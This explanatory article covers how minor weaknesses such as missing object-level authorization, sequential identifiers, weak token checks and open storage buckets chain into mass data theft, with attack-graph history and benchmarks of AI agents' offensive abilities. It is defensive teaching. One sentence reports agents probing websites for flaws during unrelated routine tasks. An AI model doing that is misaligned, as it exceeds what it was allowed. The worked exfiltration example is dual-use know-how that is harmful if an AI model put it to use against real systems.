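# How AI Agents Chain Minor Misconfigurations into Large Data Theft

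## What it means to chain vulnerabilities

Chaining vulnerabilities means exploiting several weaknesses in sequence, where each one provides something needed to exploit the next. A weakness is any flaw in code, design or settings that gives someone an ability they should not have. Many weaknesses, such as a publicly reachable web address, sequential customer numbers or a storage folder with loose permissions, look minor on their own. Chained together, they can give an outsider access to all of a company's customer records. Human attackers have chained vulnerabilities for decades, and AI agents can now do it too. These agents are language models that work towards a goal by using tools, reading the results and choosing their next step.

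In a joint advisory with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2020) defined chaining as a commonly used tactic of "exploiting multiple vulnerabilities in the course of a single intrusion". The advisory concerned well-resourced hacking groups that were targeting government networks and had, in some cases, got into systems that support elections. Under CISA's definition, any intrusion that exploits several weaknesses counts as chaining. In a stricter sense, the attacker must also exploit the weaknesses in order, because each one after the first is useless without what the previous one provides.

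### How a web service hands out data

A clinic lets patients look up their test results in a phone app. When a patient opens the results page, the app fetches the results from the clinic's server through an API (application programming interface), a set of addresses on the server to which programs can send requests. The request includes a token, a piece of data the server issued when the patient logged in, which shows who the app is acting for and what it may do. The request also includes the record's identifier, such as 48213. The server finds that record and sends it back. If the result includes a scan, the image is probably stored in separate storage that the clinic rents from a cloud provider, and the server replies with a link to the file.

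Any program that sends the same request as the app gets the same reply, so the safety of the records depends on what the server checks before it replies.

When someone requests data, a system has to check both who is asking (authentication) and what that person may read (authorization). The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a standard list of software weaknesses, also treats verifying an identity as separate from deciding which resources that identity may reach.

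Authentication and authorization are easy to confuse because a server can do the first correctly and skip the second. Suppose the clinic's server confirms that a request comes from Anna's account and then returns record 48214, which belongs to somebody else, because no programmer wrote the second check. The login was genuine, the request was well formed and the record exists, so nothing in the server's logs looks like a break-in. The missing check, that this user may read this particular record, is called object-level authorization. The server has to make it on every request because the app specifies which records it needs only after login.

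Suppose the clinic also has a forgotten test page that lets anyone open an account without being a patient, and that its record identifiers are sequential. On its own, the test page gives a stranger only an empty account, and sequential identifiers do no harm if the server checks every request. The missing check is the most serious of the three weaknesses, but a tester might well give it a lower severity rating if they believed that only real patients could log in and that nobody could guess a record number. Together, the three weaknesses let a stranger obtain a valid token, work out every identifier and read every record. The stranger could then exfiltrate the data, meaning copy it out of the system without permission, by repeating one ordinary request for each record.

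A scanner or human tester would normally report each of these weaknesses as a separate finding with its own severity score. The real leaks discussed later mostly involve the same few parts of the exchange: the API, the identifiers, the token checks and the file storage.

### Flaws with a catalogue entry and flaws without one

Much of everyday security work relies on the public catalogue of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program. The program gives each publicly disclosed flaw in a product an identifier, so that the maker, the customer and the scanning tool can all refer to the same flaw. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) uses numbers to identify types of flaw rather than specific flaws in specific products, according to *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a glossary entry from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF.

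The rules for assigning CVE numbers exclude most of what went wrong at the clinic. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, guide the organisations that assign the numbers, many of which are software makers. These organisations should treat an insecure default setting as a vulnerability, but not a setting that an authorized user has changed from its default if the effects of the change are well documented or commonly understood. They should not assign numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, and they must not assign one to a flaw that nobody is going to disclose. Flaws in cloud services can receive numbers, and some hosted products do have entries.

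The clinic's record system isn't available to anyone else, and the missing check and guessable identifiers are design faults in that one system. If an administrator had also opened the storage folder to the public, that would be a setting the user chose. The clinic could install the updates for every catalogued flaw and still be exposed to the whole chain.

A misconfiguration is a weakness in how someone set a system up, and it can exist even when the product's code has no fault. NIST, the US standards institute, generally counts configuration problems as vulnerabilities, but one of its product-testing programmes reserves "vulnerability" for software flaws, according to the *misconfiguration* entry in NIST's glossary. The broader word "weakness" covers both, and the distinction doesn't matter to an attacker who is chaining them together.

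In May 2026 Microsoft attributed more than half of the successful attacks it saw on cloud-native workloads (programs built to run on rented cloud infrastructure) to misconfigurations. The figure covers only the systems that Microsoft's own security product monitors. Microsoft uses the term "exploitable misconfiguration" for the dangerous cases, which combine two conditions: the public can reach a service, and its authentication or authorization is weak or missing.

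Two of Microsoft's examples show how a weakness can come from a product's defaults or from how its operator sets it up. Mage AI, a tool for building data pipelines, had a standard installation for one common platform that put its control page on the open internet with no login, and attackers were exploiting it. The makers changed this insecure default after Microsoft reported it. Another tool, kagent, which runs AI agents on a company's servers, also came without a login but stayed off the public internet unless its operator put it there. If the operator did, anyone could give orders to agents with broad powers over the system, and both the missing login and the operator's choice would be responsible.

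The catalogue also has no natural place for a chain. MITRE defines a chain as a sequence in which one weakness creates the conditions for another. In its example, a calculation error makes a program reserve too little memory, and the program then writes data past the end of it. The CVE rules count a pair like that as one vulnerability, because the second error happens only when the first does. Flaws that can be fixed independently should get separate numbers. The clinic's three weaknesses can be fixed independently, so even if all of them qualified, the catalogue would have three entries and none for the path that connects them.

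### Lists and graphs

In the late 1990s, Cynthia Phillips and Laura Swiler proposed recording an attacker's path by drawing the network as a graph, a diagram of points connected by lines. Each point stands for what the attacker has achieved so far, and each line stands for an action that leads from one state to the next. *Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026), a history of the idea, credits them with the original formulation of what the field calls an attack graph. Others later automated the drawing and scaled it up to the networks of large companies.

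The best-known wording comes from John Lambert, a Microsoft security specialist, in *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*, a post the company published on 26 April 2015. He warned that attackers would keep winning until this changed. Lambert complained that defenders list their machines, rank them by importance and guard them in that order, although the machines and accounts form a web in which they depend on one another.

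Lambert illustrated this with a shared server that hundreds of employees log on to. An attacker who controls it can collect their credentials as they log on. Two of those employees are administrators on two other machines, where the attacker can get two more accounts, both with administrator rights on the system the company most wants to protect. The shared server might rank low on an inventory, but in the graph it is a few steps from the most valuable machine. Lambert concluded that everything on such a path needs to be protected as strongly as the system at its end. After the first break-in, every step in his example uses a right that somebody granted on purpose, which is part of why a search for faulty products would miss the path.

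Lambert thought defenders could still win, because they can have complete information about their own network, while an attacker has to study it piece by piece. That advantage helps only if defenders use it, and its size depends on how much effort the attacker needs to study the network.

### What AI agents changed

Organisations have long paid for penetration tests, which are authorized attempts to break into their systems. For most of that history, scanners and similar tools automated single tasks, while an analyst read the output and decided what to try next. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) also describes attempts to automate the chaining, with tools such as Cauldron, which combined scanner output, a map of the network and a database of known exploits to work out likely attack paths. These tools depended on vulnerability databases and attack models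 that experts had prepared in advance, and they handled unfamiliar flaws badly. A missing check in a clinic's home-made API is one such flaw, because it appears in no database.

A language model can read material that nobody prepared for it, such as error messages, documentation and source code. Connected to tools, it runs in a loop that T Y and Nath call observe, plan and act. It reads the result of its last action, decides what that implies and acts again. An agent with an account at the clinic would see that its own record is number 48213 and could infer that 48212 probably exists too, even if nobody had written a rule about clinics. This ability is the main reason agents matter for misconfigurations and design faults in particular, where older tools had the least information to work with.

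Agents' ability to do this has changed quickly. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested ten professionals and several agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The best configuration of ARTEMIS, the research team's own agent, placed second overall. Nine of its eleven reports were valid, whereas eight of the ten professionals filed no false reports. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional. Most of the other agents, including some built on the same models as ARTEMIS, did worse than most of the professionals, so the software around the model mattered a good deal. The study scored each finding separately, by difficulty and severity, so it is better evidence of how well agents find weaknesses than of how well they chain them.

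The research record on chaining is weaker up to this year. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026, conducted by researchers at California State University, San Bernardino. The review found that agents could manage the separate stages of an attack but often lost track of credentials, sessions and routes when moving from one stage to the next. On one benchmark in the review, the success rate for the whole sequence was 31%. An exception was Incalmo, a research system that reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the best competing approach did so in 3.

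Newer models have surpassed much of that record. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps in order. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, covers complete attack workflows in which the model must plan and recover from its own failures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Simulations are somewhat easier to attack than real networks, and AISI notes that its own have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Even so, some agents can now carry out a long sequence of attack steps.

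In the chains discussed here, an agent combines the vulnerabilities, whether for an attacker, for an authorized tester or while pursuing an ordinary task. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*, reports that the research group Transluce found agents probing data providers for flaws during routine tasks. Nobody had given these agents a security task, though looking for flaws is only the first step towards a chain. Attacks that trick an agent with hidden instructions, for example in a web page it reads, are a different problem because the agent is the target. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) also treats the security of agents and the use of agents in attack and defence as separate lines of research.

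## Four common weaknesses and what each one gives away

Each part of the exchange between the clinic's app and its server has its own common weakness. The operator may leave parts of an API open to anyone, give records predictable IDs, accept tokens without fully checking them, or let too many people read the stored files. All four have well-known fixes.

The largest count of such flaws is *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of the risks in web software. Security companies such as Veracode, Sonar and Bugcrowd gave OWASP test results for more than 2.8 million applications. OWASP ranked broken access control first, a category that includes the missing object-level check, and moved security misconfiguration up from fifth place to second. On average, 3.73% of the tested applications had at least one weakness from the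 access-control category, and 3.00% had at least one from the misconfiguration category.

These percentages probably understate the problem. Resilient Cyber's newsletter issue *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* puts the 3.73% next to another OWASP statement, that 100% of the tested applications had some form of broken access control. The two contradict each other as worded, probably because 3.73% is an average over the 40 types of weakness in the category. If each type occurred independently in 3.73% of applications, about 78% of applications would have at least one, which is still short of 100% but far above 3.73%. OWASP also cautions that its data mostly covers what the industry can test automatically, and automatic tests often fail to detect a missing object-level check.

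### Exposed APIs

An operator should know every endpoint, or address at which its server accepts requests, and decide who may use each one. Some endpoints have to be public, such as the login page, which users must reach before they log in. The others should refuse any request that lacks valid credentials and reveal as little as possible when they do.

Operators lose track of what they are running. Developers release the second version of an API and leave the first one up for customers who haven't updated their app, or a team opens a test server for an afternoon and nobody closes it. SecureLayer7's *OWASP API Top 10*, a summary of OWASP's separate list for APIs, groups forgotten versions, undocumented endpoints and public test environments under improper inventory management. A phone app or web page has to contain the address of any endpoint it uses, so anyone with a copy can find the address,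 even though the developer may assume that leaving it unpublished keeps it hidden.

An endpoint with no authentication lets an outsider do whatever it was built to do. That may be only reading a list of opening hours, or it may be creating accounts.

Publishing the schema of an internal API gives outsiders the same plan of the system that its developers have, though not direct access to it. A schema is a machine-readable description that lists an API's endpoints, the inputs each one expects and the data it returns. Companies publish schemas on purpose when they want other firms to build on their API. Schemas are useful to defenders for the same reason. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), a joint advisory from CISA, the US National Security Agency and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, notes that good scanning tools often read an API's documentation to build a model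 of the application.

Verbose error messages are another common weakness. When a request fails, the server should report the failure and keep the details in its own log. A server left on its development settings may also send back the name of the database, the code that failed or the input it expected, and the sender can use each failure to write a better request. Even a short error can reveal something. If a server replies "not found" when a record doesn't exist and "forbidden" when it exists but belongs to somebody else, an outsider can learn which identifiers are in use without reading any records.

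A public schema or a detailed error message usually gets a low severity rating because it contains no customer data. That rating is right only if the other checks are in place. Security shouldn't depend on hiding the documentation, and the schema would be of little use to an attacker if every endpoint checked its callers properly, but the person who assigns the rating often hasn't tested whether they do.

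The standard fixes are mostly routine maintenance. OWASP's advice on misconfiguration, which myctrl.tools reproduces, includes removing unused features, automatically verifying settings in every environment, and adding a central filter as a backup to catch overly detailed error messages. Microsoft recommends deciding explicitly whether to allow public access to each service and keeping a running record of which AI services exist, what they can reach and who can reach them.

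The newest measurements of exposed endpoints concern AI systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for AI agents to use outside tools and data, which programs called MCP servers provide. The protocol supports authorization but doesn't require it. Microsoft found in May 2026 that 15% of the remote MCP servers in its monitoring data gave access to sensitive data and functions without authentication. In the cases it describes, strangers could use ticketing systems, HR systems and private code repositories. These servers carried out each request with their own permissions rather than the requester's, so a stranger could do whatever the server could do.

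A September 2026 survey produced a much worse figure. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the internet. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, meaning the server required credentials before responding. The two results are compatible because Microsoft counted remote servers in the cloud systems it monitors, including well-protected ones, while Mysterium counted endpoints that were already exposed. Some of the other 98% may also require a login in another way or be public on purpose.

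### Predictable identifiers

Every record needs an identifier, and the easiest method is to number records in order, which most databases can do automatically. The numbers don't need to be secret as long as the server makes the object-level check.

Sequential numbers let an outsider list every identifier in use. The outsider can also compare two numbers issued a week apart to see how many records the company added that week.

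Suppose a company has two million records, numbered from 1 to 2,000,000. Every number in that range will match a record unless someone has deleted it. If the server doesn't check whether the requester is allowed to read a record, a program that makes ten requests a second can collect them all in a little over two days.

The usual alternative is a UUID, or universally unique identifier. In the current standard, Davis, Peabody and Leach, in *Universally Unique IDentifiers (UUIDs)*, define several versions, all 128 bits long. Version 4 uses 6 bits to mark the format and fills the other 122 at random. The number of possible values is therefore

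2^122 ≈ 5.3 × 10^36.

With two million of these values in use, the average number of guesses needed for one hit is

(5.3 × 10^36) / (2 × 10^6) ≈ 2.7 × 10^30.

At a million guesses a second, far more than an ordinary web service would answer, the first hit would take roughly 80 million billion years.

Even an identifier that looks long can be short enough to guess. EC-Council's *What Is an Insecure Direct Object Reference (IDOR)?* uses the example of nine-digit user numbers. There are a billion possible numbers, so if two million are in use, one guess in 500 succeeds, even if the company assigns them at random. At ten requests a second, an attacker would get a new record about every 50 seconds.

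The UUID version matters too. A version 1 UUID looks as random as a version 4, but it consists of a timestamp in steps of 100 nanoseconds, a short counter and a number that usually identifies the machine. Someone who has one such identifier, and knows to the second when the same machine created another, may need to try only about ten million candidates to find the other. Developers also have a reason to avoid version 4. Its random values are scattered across a database's index, and Davis and colleagues warn that this can slow the database dramatically. Partly for this reason, the standard now includes versions that sort by time.

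CISA and its partners advise developers to replace exposed identifiers with random UUIDs, but add that these "should not be used for security capabilities". An unguessable identifier makes a record harder to find but doesn't control who may read it.

People and programs don't protect identifiers as they protect passwords. Identifiers turn up in web addresses, browser histories, server logs, emails and the replies to other requests. If one endpoint returns a list of them, an attacker doesn't need to make the 2.7 × 10^30 guesses. An identifier works the same way for everyone who has it. A nurse who had good reason to open a record last year still knows its identifier after leaving the clinic. A server that relies on the identifier being secret can't withdraw the nurse's access without changing the identifier for everyone. Y-Security's *Insecure Direct Object Reference Prevention Cheat Sheet*,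 a copy of OWASP's guidance, therefore treats random identifiers as an extra layer of defence and the access check as essential.

Developers leave that check out because the app runs normally without it. OWASP explains in *API1:2023 (Broken Object Level Authorization)*, the first entry on its API list, that servers usually don't keep full track of what each client is doing and rely on the identifiers in the request to decide what to fetch. The app only asks for Anna's own records, so everything works in testing.

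No software library can supply the check, because the rule is different in every system. At a clinic, patients may read their own results, parents may read those of their young children, and doctors may read those of the patients they treat. CISA and its partners say this is why the flaw is hard to prevent after development. Developers have to apply the rule in every function that takes an identifier, and forgetting one is enough to expose the records. Y-Security recommends building the rule into the search. The server then searches only the records that the logged-in user may see, rather than searching all of them and checking the result afterwards, so a request for any other record finds nothing.

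Testers commonly treat sequential identifiers as an observation, not a flaw. OWASP rates even a missing authorization check as having only moderate technical impact, though it calls the weakness widespread, easy to exploit and easy to detect. A moderate rating makes sense for a single request, which exposes one record, but it is much too low when the attacker can also list every identifier.

The flaw is "easy to detect" for a person, who can see from the reply whether a request for somebody else's record worked. It is harder to detect with a scanner, because the request is valid and the reply looks normal no matter whose record it contains. CISA and its partners warn that many scanning tools can't find the flaw at all, and that others need special configuration and custom rules. They suggest that testers log in as users with different privileges and try the same requests from each account.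 They also suggest watching the logs for unusual numbers of "not found" and "forbidden" errors, which are typical when somebody is guessing identifiers. Watching for errors works well if identifiers are random, but if they are sequential and access isn't checked, almost every guess succeeds and the logs show hardly any errors.

### Weak token validation

Many services use JSON Web Tokens, or JWTs. A JWT lists who the user is, which system issued the token, which service it is for, when it expires and often what it permits. The issuer signs this information with a cryptographic key. In the common signed form, anyone can read the information, but changing it without the key makes the signature invalid.

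The service that receives a token has to check several things before acting on it.

| Check | What the service confirms | What an omission permits |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The issuer signed exactly these statements, using an approved method | Anyone can write a token in any user's name |
| Issuer | The key belongs to the named issuer, and the service trusts that issuer | The owner of some other system's key can issue tokens for this service |
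| Intended audience | The issuer made the token for this service | A token for one service also opens another |
| Expiry | The token is still within its period of validity | A stolen token works indefinitely |
| Scope | The token covers this kind of action | Someone with a read-only token can change or delete data |
| Match to the requested record | This user may read this particular record | Any logged-in user can read everybody's records |

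Much of the current advice on the token itself comes from *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026), a July draft that would replace Sheffer's 2020 guidance. It attributes known attacks to gaps in the original specification, incomplete software libraries and mistakes by the developers who used them.

Several of these attacks concern the signature. A token includes the name of its signing method, and some libraries applied whatever method was named. The permitted names include one for "no signature", so an attacker could write a token, label it as unsigned and have it accepted. When some developers blocked that name, attackers used a variant spelling. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that a service should keep its own short list of acceptable methods and reject everything else, because a list of forbidden values can't cover every unsafe one. They also forbid using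 a memorable password as a signing key. Anyone who obtains one token signed that way can guess passwords on their own computer until one fits, and can then issue tokens freely.

Developers often assume that a valid signature proves more than it does. *JWT Validation Done Right*, a checklist from LoginRadius, a company that sells login software, warns that a signature doesn't show whether the issuer made the token for this service or whether somebody is reusing it. Imagine that the clinic and a pharmacy use the same login provider, so both receive tokens with genuine signatures. If the clinic's server doesn't check a token's audience, meaning the service it was made for, the pharmacy could use a token that a customer sent it to open that customer's medical results. Sheffer and colleagues therefore require an audience statement whenever an issuer serves more than one application, and tell services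 to reject any token where it is missing or wrong.

A similar confusion can arise between two kinds of token from the same provider. An ID token shows an app who has logged in, and an access token lets the app call an API. Curity, another vendor of login software, advises developers never to use one in place of the other. The draft's remedy is to label each token with its type and check the label.

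A service can usually verify a signed token without contacting the issuer, so the issuer has no simple way to cancel a token after issuing it. A thief can use a stolen token until it expires, so Curity recommends short lifetimes.

A token's scope limits what anyone holding it can do. A program that sends appointment reminders needs to read dates and phone numbers, but its token shouldn't let it open test results. If the server ignores the scope, a token stolen from the reminder program is as serious a loss as one stolen from the records system.

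Matching the user to the requested record is object-level authorization again. The table includes it because developers often believe that token validation covers it. A typical token identifies Anna but doesn't list her records, so the service has to look those up in its own data.

A missing signature check is clearly serious. The audience and expiry faults look milder because an attacker may not have the token needed to exploit them, such as a genuine token for a sister service or an old token from a log file. A tester without such a token can only report a theoretical problem, but an attacker who has already found a way to get one can exploit the fault.

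There is less evidence about how common these faults are. OWASP ranks authentication failures seventh on its 2025 list, the same position as before, and thinks the growing use of standard frameworks is reducing them. The category covers 36 types of weakness, with no separate figure for tokens. The standard fix is a well-maintained library, which should handle signatures and expiry well. But the developer still has to specify which issuers, audiences and signing methods to accept, and the library can't determine which records belong to whom.

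### Misconfigured storage

Companies usually keep scans, invoices, backups and other files in a bucket, which is a named container in a cloud provider's storage service. The bucket should be private, and only the programs that need it should have access. When a user requests a file, the company's server checks that the user is allowed to have it, then either sends the file or creates a temporary link to it.

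Someone may expose private files by making a whole storage bucket public, perhaps because it also holds the images for the company's website. Someone may also grant access to a group that is larger than it sounds. In Amazon's storage service, for instance, "AuthenticatedUsers" covers anyone with an Amazon cloud account, not just the company's own staff. Temporary links can also last too long. Anyone who has the link can open the file, so if it works for several years, someone who finds it in an old email may still be able to use it.

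The most valuable thing in an open bucket may be a secret left in a file, such as a password in a backup or an access key in a settings file. Anyone who reads the file can use the secret to enter a different system, which may have no weakness of its own.

Encrypting the stored files doesn't help in these cases, because anyone with permission to read a bucket receives the decrypted data (Goldberg and Engelberg, 2026, *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings*). This kind of encryption protects against someone who gets hold of the provider's disks.

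An outsider has to know a bucket's name, but many names can be guessed because people choose them. They use company names, ordinary words and technical terms, much as they do in passwords. There are about 10^101 possible names, according to *Stratosphere* (Cable, Gregory and colleagues, 2021). That is far more than the number of version 4 UUIDs, but UUIDs are hard to guess because they are also random. Cable and colleagues used methods from research on password guessing, along with names from public sources, to collect 2.1 million buckets. Of the public ones, 10.6% appeared to contain sensitive files, judging by the file names. The team did not open the files.

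That share is close to the 10% found in an older survey of almost 200,000 buckets, cited in *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023). The sensitive files in that survey included passports and financial records. Cable and colleagues also found that 5% of private Amazon buckets with readable permission settings let anyone change those settings. A simple survey would count such a bucket as private, although any stranger could open it. When the team set up 35 vulnerable buckets, uninvited visitors arrived within a day, while Amazon took four months to send a warning. These counts are five years old and cover only buckets whose names the team could guess or observe, so they don't give the share of all buckets that are exposed today.

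Security products disagree about how serious an open bucket is, partly because they test for different conditions. Palo Alto Networks' *S3 Bucket does not have public access blocks misconfiguration detected in code* assigns a "low" severity to a missing setting that would prevent anyone from making the bucket public by accident. A bucket without that setting may still be private. Trend Micro's *S3 Bucket Public Read Access* assigns a "very high" risk level to a bucket whose list of files is open to everyone, because a stranger can use the list to find files with badly set permissions. The list helps a stranger find files much as sequential numbering helps them find records, though a tester who sees nothing private in the file names might consider it minor.

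The fixes are to block public access for the whole account and make exceptions deliberately, give each program only the rights it needs, make links expire within minutes or hours, and keep passwords and keys in a store built for them. Permissions change over time, so a single review isn't enough. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends a repeating process of detecting over-broad bucket permissions, correcting them and monitoring.

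Most monitoring alerts may be wrong. Goldberg and Engelberg's survey of related work includes a controlled study of this problem, Dikshant and Verma's *Precision over Noise* (2025). Dikshant and Verma built a simulated company environment with more than 1,000 Amazon buckets and various access settings, then ran a commercial cloud security product on it for three weeks, with more than 20 default rules about public access. They classified the resulting alerts by hand, according to whether the bucket posed a real, exploitable risk, and found that more than 80% were false positives.

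The rules flagged buckets that were closed to outsiders because each rule checked only one setting. Some buckets had old access lists that no longer had any effect but still triggered several overlapping rules. Others had the protective block switched off, but a separate policy allowed access only from inside the company.

Dikshant and Verma then wrote one rule to replace the defaults. It checks the access lists, the policies, the protective block and any label marking the contents as sensitive, and raises an alert only when several signs of risk occur together. They report that it cut alerts by more than 98%, raised no false ones and missed no known exposure. Removing the false alerts could account for a drop of only about 80%, so most of the remaining reduction must have come from merging several alerts about the same bucket into one.

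The 80% figure is useful evidence that default alerts can be very noisy, but it comes from one unnamed product and from buckets the researchers configured themselves. The new rule's perfect score is weaker evidence because the researchers tuned the rule repeatedly and decided which alerts were false. In a related study by the same pair, which Goldberg and Engelberg cite, actively testing whether a resource was reachable cut false positives by 93% on average.

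Frequent false alarms help explain why real exposures stay open, because analysts who have dismissed four alerts are likely to dismiss the fifth. Stricter rules can also miss real exposures. A public bucket that holds only a list of customer numbers may carry no sensitive label, and an analyst who looks only at its contents could reasonably mark the alert as false.

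## How separate weaknesses join into one path

A list of customer numbers in an open storage bucket is dangerous only if somebody can use the numbers elsewhere. To judge the danger, an analyst has to know what an attacker needs to exploit a weakness and what the attacker gains by doing so, which researchers call the weakness's preconditions and effects. Two weaknesses join into a path when an effect of one is a precondition of the other.

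### Preconditions and effects

Suppose a settings file in a company's open storage bucket contains the password to a database. Anyone who knows the bucket's name can read the file, and anyone who can also reach the database over the network can then log in and read the data. The two steps form a chain because the first reveals the password that the second requires.

In symbols, let S be the set of facts that currently help the attacker, such as "the bucket is public" or "the attacker has the password". Each link e has a set of preconditions, pre(e), and a set of effects, post(e). The attacker can use the link when S contains all of its preconditions:

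pre(e) ⊆ S

Using the link adds its effects to S:

new S = S ∪ post(e)

A chain is a sequence of links that the attacker can use in order, and the last link adds the attacker's goal to S.

The attacker needs both the password and the connection to log in to the database, which is an AND condition. If an employee also emailed the password to a supplier, the attacker can learn it from either copy, which is an OR condition. An attack graph shows all such links together. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, defines it as a compact representation of every path that ends with the intruder reaching the goal.

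*A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) represents facts and attack steps as separate points in a graph. A step needs every fact attached to it (AND), while a fact needs only one of the steps that lead to it (OR). In the paper's example, an attacker who controls a company's web server wants to change files on its file server. The attacker can exploit a bug in the file server's software or use file-sharing settings that already let the web server write there. Some of the files are programs that employees' workstations run, so changing them eventually gives the attacker control of a workstation too. Fixing the bug would still leave the route through the file-sharing settings open.

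A program can check whether any chain reaches the goal. It starts with the set of facts that hold before the attack, finds every link whose preconditions are all in the set, and adds the effects of those links to the set. It repeats this until a round adds nothing new. If the set then contains the goal, at least one chain exists, and the program can recover one by working backwards.

This procedure only adds to S, so it assumes that an attacker never loses an ability once gained, an assumption called monotonicity. Real attackers do lose abilities, but the assumption made attack graphs practical for large networks.

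### How the graphs became practical

In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, Swiler and Phillips (1998) objected that scanners checked a "laundry list" of conditions on each machine but didn't show how these led to a break-in. Scanners therefore couldn't identify linked attacks that did more harm together than any one did alone. Swiler and Phillips proposed a system that takes generic templates of attack steps, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's tools and skill. It matches the templates to the network and connects those that fit. The resulting path can be a new attack even if every step is well known.

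Swiler and Phillips credit the basic idea of an attack graph to Fred Cohen, a colleague at Sandia National Laboratories. In *Model-based Cybersecurity Analysis*, Enoch, Ge and colleagues (2021) trace this family of models to Dacier and Deswarte's privilege graph, in which the points are privileges and the lines are vulnerabilities. Swiler and Phillips's main contribution in their 1998 paper was a method for generating an attack graph from a description of a network, though they hadn't yet tried it at a realistic size.

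In 2002, Sheyner and colleagues automatically generated complete attack graphs, in a paper later reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004). They used a model checker, a program that tests whether a design can ever reach a forbidden state. A model checker normally stops after finding one sequence of events that leads there. Sheyner's team modified theirs to output every such sequence, so the graph provably contained every attack that the model allowed.

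The analysis took about five seconds for a small example with two target machines behind a firewall and an alarm system watching the traffic from outside. Adding two machines and four types of attack increased the graph to 5,948 points and 68,364 lines, and the time to two hours. Checking took only five minutes of that, and building the graph took the rest.

The graphs grew so fast because each point described the whole network at one moment. Ten independent attack steps give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of completed steps and can be taken in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Most of this detail is useless to a defender, who wants to know what the attacker can reach, not the order of unrelated steps.

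In the same year, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik's *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* removed that detail by assuming monotonicity, which means that attackers never lose anything they have gained. The order of independent steps then doesn't matter, and the graph needs only one point for each fact, or at most 229 points for Sheyner's larger example. Every round of their procedure has to add at least one fact or the procedure stops, so there can't be more rounds than facts. With A facts and E links, its running time grows no faster than A² × E, whereas the number of possible network states grows exponentially with A.

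Ammann and colleagues also showed how much a graph can leave out. In a small network much like Sheyner's, they counted 30 ways of applying four attacks to particular machines. Only 8 were part of any chain that reached the goal, and they formed three chains.

Somebody still had to describe each attack by hand. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) automated much of that work. The system imports scanner results and entries from public vulnerability databases as facts, then applies 24 general rules about how attacks work. One rule covers any bug that lets an outsider run programs on a server, so a newly discovered bug of that type needs no new rule. *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) found no earlier system that had analysed more than 20 machines. MulVAL's reasoning step took about 16 seconds for a simulated network of 2,000 machines.

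The MulVAL team also tested the tool on part of a real network with about 700 users. The workstations had four known vulnerabilities, but only one gave an outsider a way in. The other three required an account on the workstation, and the administrators trusted everyone who had one. They fixed the vulnerability open to outsiders and could leave the others, because fixing those would have meant restarting machines that people were using. So an attack graph can also show that a finding is less urgent than it looks, provided the assumptions about trust are right.

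MulVAL couldn't reason about bugs whose only effect was to leak information, because the databases didn't specify what information leaked. Ou and colleagues considered this acceptable because 84% of the bugs in their sample had other effects that the system could handle. But a public schema or a predictable identifier gives an attacker only information, so a tool with this limitation would miss many of the links described here.

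Longueira-Romero, Flores and colleagues (2023) note in *Gotta Catch 'em All* that existing databases don't directly show how two vulnerabilities are related, and that it isn't always obvious whether an attacker could chain them. Dos Santos has an AI agent record the connections as it works, using labels such as "requires" and "yields" that correspond to preconditions and effects.

### An appointment service with two million documents

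A hypothetical company runs an online appointment service for several hundred clinics. It stores two million patient documents, mostly referral letters and test results. Anyone can open an account, because new patients need to book appointments.

The service has four faults. Its schema is public, and it numbers documents sequentially. Its document service, which finds a document and returns a link to the file, accepts any validly signed token without checking whose record the request is for. The storage system then sends the file to anyone who has the link.

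| Fault | What it gives an outsider on its own | What it adds to the path |
|---|---|---|
| Public schema | Knowledge of how to request a document | The correct form of the request |
| Documents numbered in order | A list of the numbers in use | A number for every document |
| No check on whose record the request is for | Nothing, without a token and a document number | A link to any patient's file |
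| Storage that accepts any holder of a link | Nothing, without a link | The file itself |

An outsider opens an account as a new patient, which the service normally allows, and receives a valid token that should give access only to their own documents. They upload a letter, which receives the number 2,000,001, and can infer that the lower numbers belong to other people's documents. They learn from the schema what a request to the document service should contain.

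They then use their own token to request somebody else's document. The document service confirms that the signature is genuine and returns a link to the file. The storage system doesn't require a token, so the link is enough to open the file.

The path has two AND steps:

token + form of request + document number + missing check → link to the file

link to the file + storage that accepts any holder → document

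The outsider can repeat this for every number. If they request 50 documents a second and download the files at the same time, copying the whole store takes

2,000,000 ÷ 50 = 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours.

Copying a store of two million documents at one document a second takes about 23 days. If the average document is half a megabyte, the store holds one terabyte, and copying 50 documents a second needs a connection of 200 megabits a second. Neither speed requires unusual equipment.

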